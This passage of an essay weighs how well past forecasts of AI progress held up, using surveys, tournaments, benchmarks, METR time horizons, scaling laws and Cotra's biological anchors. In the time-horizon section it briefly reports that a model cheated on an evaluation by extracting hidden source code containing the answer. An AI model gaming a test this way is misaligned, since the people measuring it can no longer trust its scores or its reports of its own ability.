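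One was to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student scored 90. The other was to prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. In 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model, working without human input, solved a problem that had been open for eight decades. The Washington Post quoted the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling the solution "spectacular". People still chose the problem, however, and a strict judge might object to that.

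| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
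| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2025 | −26 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026 | −40 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | Not yet | At least +6 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | No clear success | At least +5 |

Across these two milestones and the 11 that Alexander dated, the median error is −4 years, meaning AI reached the milestone four years earlier than forecast. Five of the 13 forecasts fall within a 30% window. The other eight fall outside it because AI reached the milestone sooner than expected.

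This count makes researchers look more pessimistic than they were, because it leaves out milestones that AI has not reached. One is laundry, which requires a robot as well as software. Another is StarCraft, a strategy video game. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, and the company then stopped working on the game. That milestone may remain unmet mainly because nobody kept trying.

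Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and Alexander thought the results were terrible. ChatGPT came out three months later, and judges ruled that it had reached five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached, such as poker. But the 2022 group did far better on mathematics than the 2016 group. Its median forecasts were 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for theorems, which were off by two and 11 years, compared with 26 and 40 years for the 2016 group.

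Alexander suspects that respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The two surveys were six years apart, and the median milestone's date moved back by three years between them. If people always say that AI is about six years from writing a history essay, they will look accurate in one survey and wrong in the next. This resembles the habit that Armstrong and Sotala found, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether it also explains why more recent surveys give earlier dates for AGI.

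### Benchmarks and tournaments

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, which leaves less room to argue about whether AI has succeeded. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from a forecasting platform. The best model could then solve about 7% of MATH, a collection of high school competition problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But on two tests of computer vision, their forecasts were within about four points of the results.

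A year later, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had thought the actual results on AI were unlikely.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
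| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same tournament included questions about physical machines, and on those forecasters overestimated progress instead of underestimating it. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes among specialists and 0.32 million among superforecasters, but machines captured only 0.01 million. Engineers already knew how to do both in 2022 and had built working plants.

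Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the many questions about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

Its later project, LEAP, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Within 15 months AI had done so for two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the doubters had argued that such problems needed creative leaps that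 language models couldn't make.

Forecasters on Metaculus were no better. In November 2025, their median forecast for when anyone would next solve a Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031, on a question listed beside isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). The solution came five years before that date, and two years before the start of the range to which forecasters gave a 50% chance.

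AI also quickly overtook the panel's forecasts for programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This apparent five-year error comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

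*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which experts forecast METR's time horizon. This measures the length, in human working time, of software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

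*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had instead expected progress to be faster than it was. That analysis predates ChatGPT and most of the surprises described above.

### Forecasts for the year ahead

People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. The group was very bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

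| Measure for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
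| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents underestimated progress on two other benchmarks and overestimated progress on fixing software. Their largest proportional error was on public concern, which they put at more than three times its actual level. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, where a sceptic about AI's usefulness would expect an overestimate. An outdated starting figure explains some of that shortfall, but Epoch AI calculates that with the right figure, and growth at the high end of what respondents assumed, the forecast would still have been only about $19 billion.

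They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by saying 50% each time.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them the year after. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, since bold predictions should often fail.

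Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) attaches probabilities to forecasts of AI. In January 2026, the author chose five kinds of task and named two feats for each, one that AI had about an 80% chance of achieving by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, which was one of the 20% forecasts. No AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had documented one running a child's birthday party. Overall, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Other people had told the author in January that the forecasts were too bullish.

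*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of this kind and an aggressive one. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, and the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. At 65%, something due a year after publication takes about 18 months, a slippage of 54%. At 70–90%, the slippage is between 11% and 43%.

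There were some large differences between individual predictions and the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in the first grading, while its valuation and its score on SWE-bench were behind. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national project, which had not happened by mid-2026. Public attention to AI was lower than forecast, which the authors call their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure.

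The first grading confused readers by giving a pace of only 17% for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The authors explained in comments at the newsletter Second Thoughts that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. They think uplift has risen about as fast as forecast, but from a lower starting point.

Authors who grade their own work have an interest in the result, and these authors also chose the measures. In the first grading, 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. But FutureSearch, a rival whose forecasters studied the scenario before publication and expected slower progress, also wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. The central claim, about 2027, is still unresolved.

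### Forecasts that came too early

The builders of self-driving cars made the opposite mistake, as Brooks's list of failed industry predictions showed. The table shows how accurate three of the best-known forecasts were.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | +3 |
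| Ford, 2016: a car with no steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | At least +5 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a very small service in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car | At least +5 |

The kind of car Brin predicted arrived in one city after eight years instead of five, an error no worse than a typical rocket company's. The other two forecasts, which were about selling or deploying vehicles in quantity, were much less accurate. A forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The abilities build up faster than they are put to use, since regulation can hold back cars whose software already works.

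The same gap is clearer in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images.

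He was more accurate on that narrower claim. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers while reading 44% fewer scans. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Company leaders have also predicted progress in programming too early, though by less. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that this had not happened by the September deadline, though it calls the situation complicated. AI was probably writing most of the code at Anthropic by then. But staff there reported working only 20–40% faster, so even a correct forecast about lines of code would have been a poor guide to how much AI was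 helping.

Forecasts of AI revenue growth have been both too high and too low. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted faster growth than has occurred, according to a two-year scorecard of the essay. The 2025 survey respondents expected much slower growth than occurred. Both forecasts were about the same industry's revenue, so the direction of the error depends on the forecaster as well as the subject.

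### Tasks, deployment and general ability

The examples so far fit fairly well with the idea that forecasters systematically expect AI to do measurable tasks later than it does, and expect deployment and general ability sooner than they arrive. But the forecasts differ in who made them as well as in what they were about. Most of the forecasts about tasks came from surveys and tournaments, while many of those about deployment came from people with something to sell. Comparing forecasts by the same people avoids this problem.

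| Forecasters | Sooner or higher than forecast | Later or lower than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey of researchers | Programming, transcription, mathematics | Laundry, StarCraft |
| 2022 tournament | Mathematics, general knowledge, reading | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| 2025 survey | Cybersecurity, computer use, revenue | Fixing software, public concern |
| Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | Mathematics, games | None clearly, with video and event planning about on schedule |

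AI's progress in mathematics came sooner than expected in three of the four sets of forecasts, and almost exactly when expected in the fourth, the 2025 survey. Computers can mark much of mathematics, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems without paying people to check the answers. AI did worse on tasks involving robots or other machines wherever forecasters considered them.

Deployment fits the idea less well. Revenue, which measures how much customers use AI, grew almost twice as much as the bullish 2025 respondents expected. People can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas a driverless taxi needs a car, a permit and a very low accident rate. It seems more accurate to say that forecasters expect deployment too early where mistakes are dangerous or someone has to install machinery.

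Early forecasts of general AI ability predicted it too soon. Most modern forecasts give dates that have not yet passed, so nobody can yet say whether they are also too early.

### Could the scoring explain the pattern?

Some of the apparent pessimism in forecasts of when AI will do specific tasks comes from counting only events that have already happened, just as averages of finished rocket projects leave out unfinished ones. A forecast of when AI will win a gold medal can be scored as soon as AI wins one, but a forecast that put the win too early may go unscored for decades.

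Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this bias, because they get an answer either way. On these questions, the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU and the tournament's forecasts were much too low, while the 2025 forecasts were roughly right on average. So forecasters did underestimate progress for a few years, but the error may have shrunk among people who follow AI closely.

The choice of tasks also affects how far these results generalize. Planned Obsolescence concedes that it picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks suit AI. Benchmark designers also favor easily specified tasks because they need problems with clear answers. A forecaster could therefore be far too pessimistic about AI's progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about when AI will be able to run an office.

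Sceptics often suggest that companies train for the test or that test questions leak into the training data, either of which could raise scores without raising ability. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to improve results on SWE-bench, but that was the benchmark on which models did worse than forecast. Leaks can't explain the results at the 2026 Olympiad, whose problems were new, or the proof of a previously unproved theorem.

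The suspicion is better supported for software. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, although models already did well on programming benchmarks.

A question's wording can also determine whether a forecast counts as correct. One objection to LEAP's question about Millennium problems was that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which made an early "yes" almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof doesn't count because a mathematician also worked on it. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but they may have expected much the same progress as others who gave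 earlier dates.

### AI errors and known-path errors

Slippage is awkward for comparing AI with rockets or fusion. A project can finish 600% late, but nothing can happen more than 100% early, because it would have to happen before the forecast. A ratio treats both directions alike:

error ratio = longer wait ÷ shorter wait

The ratio is the longer of the forecast and actual waits divided by the shorter. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take 50 years to prove publishable theorems, and it took ten, so the ratio is 5. A rocket that takes ten years instead of the forecast two also has a ratio of 5.

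| Forecasts | Error ratio | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| NASA programs, averages by readiness level | 1.1 to 1.8 | Late |
| AI 2027, first 16 months or so | 1.1 to 1.5 | Late |
| 2016 AI milestones, 13 reached | Median 1.7, highest 5 | Mostly early |
| Six new launchers | Median 2.3, highest 7 | Late |
| EUV lithography | 2.5 to 3 | Late |
| Ignition at the National Ignition Facility | 3 | Late |
| Simon on chess | 4 | Late |
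| Metaculus on the next Millennium problem, November 2025 | 7 | Early |

By this measure, the researchers of 2016 forecast somewhat more accurately than the rocket companies, even though nobody then knew how to build a machine that could write an essay or prove a theorem. In years, the typical launcher arrived about five years later than forecast and the typical AI milestone four years earlier. If a known engineering path were what made forecasts accurate, the rocket companies' forecasts should have been much more accurate than the researchers'.

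The comparison is unfair to the launcher forecasts in several ways. They came from companies and agencies that wanted customers or money, while Grace's respondents had little to gain from any particular answer. A launcher also has to work as a whole, whereas a milestone such as transcribing speech is more like a single component. Finally, the comparison includes only the 13 milestones that AI has reached. Adding those still outstanding, such as laundry and StarCraft, would make the researchers' forecasts look less accurate, but nobody can calculate by how much yet.

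Comparing similar forecasters helps a little. Builders of self-driving cars and rockets both published dates for their own products and usually missed them by years. Brin's ratio is 1.6 and Ariane 6's is 1.7. The 2022 tournament allows a second comparison because the same people, with the same incentives, forecast both AI and physical technology. They were badly wrong about both. Their median forecasts for carbon capture, which already had working plants, were too high by a factor of at least 30.

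The largest gap in the comparison is AGI. Good's 1978 date is already off by 48 years, a ratio of at least 4, and the error will grow for as long as the explosion of scientific progress he predicted does not happen. Forecasts of modern milestones have been much more accurate, but they were for separate tasks. The researchers who made those forecasts fairly well had no more experience than Good in forecasting when one machine would be able to do all of the tasks.

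## Does AI now have a known engineering path?

In 2012 AI researchers had no working principle for a machine with general intelligence. AI companies now have a method that they repeat for each new model. They train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Then they train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Using this method at larger scale has produced more capable models for years, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers because they expect that to continue.

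This looks like a known path. The principle works, customers pay for the product, and each model differs from the last mainly in scale and training details. The next chatbot is about as mature a technology as the next generation of chips. AGI is a different product, and people disagree about whether the same approach will lead to it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

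error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Even an infinitely large model with infinite data would still have an error of 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

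For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted error is 1.94. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row of this table requires 100 times as much computation as the row above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
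| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

The formula is less exact than it looks. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data behind it and found that the formula's published constants fitted those data poorly. Their corrected formula differs from the original by 0.01 in the first row, 0.04 in the second and 0.07 in the third.

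Laboratories use the same idea to predict a model's error before they finish training it. Engineers train a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one, record each model's final error, fit a curve and extend it to the large model. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final error very closely from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Rocket engineers have no comparable method, because they can't test-fly a rocket at such a small scale.

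### From error to ability

People buy models for what they can do, and prediction error is a poor guide to that, partly because many tasks require a long run of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

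OpenAI had mixed success forecasting GPT-4's abilities. It accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on a test of whether models evaluate a past gamble by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later research has not settled how far abilities can be forecast. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted two models' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, using small models that together took 1% as much compute to train. Their predictions were less accurate on four other tests. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the multiple-choice format, in which scores depend on the probability a model gives to the listed wrong answers as well as the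 right one. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found predictable improvement with scale in only 39% of cases. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported that a simple curve could predict several test scores directly from the amount of training compute, as long as the ratio of data to model size stayed fixed.

These studies mostly concern models before they are trained further on problems a computer can mark, and that training has produced much of the recent progress. Forecasts that cover finished models can be badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a 2026 forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, of the length of task that models could do without writing out their reasoning. The forecasters' median prediction was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they estimated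 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because the model solved so much of the test.

### The time-horizon trend

The most influential trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not the time a model spends working.

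As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. If β is 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

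In the table below, the values up to early 2026 come from Import AI (2026). The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
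| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Time horizons have grown exponentially throughout, but the rate has changed. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That article predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

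When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes 5.3 doublings. At seven months each, that would have taken 37 months, until April 2028, but models got there in about 20. The error ratio is 1.9, slightly worse than the median of 1.7 for the milestones researchers guessed at in 2016. A forecaster who assumed four-month doublings would have been right almost to the month. The trend was real, but a three-year forecast depended heavily on which part of it the forecaster extended.

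### What the horizon measures

Critics have found many faults in METR's numbers, most of which affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. The main problem, according to ErnestScribbler (2026) in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, was that METR treated the human times as exact. Allowing for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

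Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise a more basic objection, which is that equal steps on the chart do not always mean equal progress. In their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

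Models have also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones, and that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer tasks, but METR also stated in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

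The biggest dispute is how well the trend predicts ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new hire who knows nothing about the project. It also reports that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from inside AI companies. An extrapolation based on METR's data put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

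Even so, an 80% horizon may exaggerate the gap, because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, even a perfect model can't succeed much more than 80% of the time on tasks of any length. The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work was around three hours. That is about a thirteenth of the working week estimated from METR's tasks.

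### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt at an engineering forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. She focused on transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model had four inputs: how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much companies would spend.

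Nobody knew the first input, so Cotra used several estimates from biology, the "anchors" of the report's name. Most started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the system had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme was the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra weighted the estimates and calculated when companies could afford that much computation. The median date was in the 2050s.

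Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs with later data, using a report card by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she missed that companies would also run each training job for longer. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They actually became about three times as efficient each year.

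A simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, and the central estimates for transformative AI were about 10^12 times higher. If the number of operations available for training grows by a factor of g each year, reaching those estimates takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined | Gap closes |
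|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 2032 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the first row's, partly because the full model allowed spending growth to slow. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development, and its median was 2043. With the corrected inputs, that version gives 2030.

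Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. In her main source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimize for it directly. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slowest on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Her adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, and even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low.

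Critics identified the estimate of algorithmic progress as a weak point early on. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses such as this one. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a fixed number instead of a range. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

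Correcting the growth rates does not test the estimate of how much computation is enough for intelligence. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but they could all be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala criticized the assumption that enough computing power will produce intelligence. That assumption has much better support now than it had in 2012, because more computation has repeatedly produced more able models, but nobody has found how much is enough.

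### Whole brain emulation

Armstrong and Sotala preferred a forecast that did not require anyone to understand intelligence. The Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published it in 2008 as a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, software would reconstruct its neurons and connections from the images, and a computer would simulate them. Sandberg and Bostrom split the job into parts, stated their assumptions and tied progress to things engineers could measure, such as the resolution of a scan.

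Sandberg and Bostrom were also unsure how much detail a simulation would need, so they estimated the computing power for different levels of detail. They estimated about 10^18 operations a second for a network of simplified neurons and 10^22 for one that closely models the neurons' electrical behavior. If the more detailed version was enough, they thought a human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

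The forecast for computing has held up. A supercomputer passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022. Scanning and modeling are much further behind. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Knowing the wiring is also not enough to model a brain. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nearly 40 years later nobody had a simulation that behaved convincingly like the worm.

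Meanwhile, AI advanced by a different route, large neural networks. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers that such networks worked, appeared in 2012, the year Armstrong and Sotala published their paper. The schedule for emulation was better argued, but a careful forecast of one route can't rule out AI arriving sooner by another.

### The case that ideas are still missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found only a few. Tsvi thinks the abilities of current systems are weak evidence that they have the rest. These systems need far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it. Tsvi also asks why anyone should expect success on familiar tasks to extend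 to new ones, and says that confident forecasters rarely explain this.

Some people inside the industry have similar doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, said in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. In a survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published earlier that year, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In 2026 The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers saw language models as a dead end and wanted new architectures.

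Demski grants many of the shortcomings but doubts that they are fundamental. Small language models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after training on about as much text as a person encounters, so the need for data may come partly from how companies train their models. Companies have also changed their methods when they approached a limit, adding training on human ratings in 2022 and on checkable problems in 2024. They can keep trying after repeated failures, and they may not need to find every missing idea themselves, because an AI that is good enough at research could help find the rest.

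Some of the evidence in this debate is now out of date. In 2025 Demski agreed that models usually made basic errors when they tried to prove new theorems. Since then AI has proved several important ones, including the Riemann hypothesis, which it proved with a mathematician. This weakens the claim that current methods can't handle anything new. But a computer can check a proof, so success in mathematics may not carry over to work where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is good.

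The two sides mainly disagree about how many ideas are missing. The two changes of method that Demski cites came about two years apart. If useful changes continue at that rate, a goal that needs one more is about two years away, and a goal that needs ten is about 20. But two events are very little data for estimating a rate, and nobody can know in advance how many new ideas a goal will need.

### Did anyone foresee reasoning models?

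Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, are the best recent test of whether forecasters can anticipate a change of method. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.

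The ideas behind o1 were public years before its release. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a method that trained a model on its own successful reasoning. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that played far better when given time to compute before each move, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and wrote that a general version of this approach could bring huge benefits. He asked what people would pay in computing costs for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In an essay published three months before o1, Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from letting models reason for longer.

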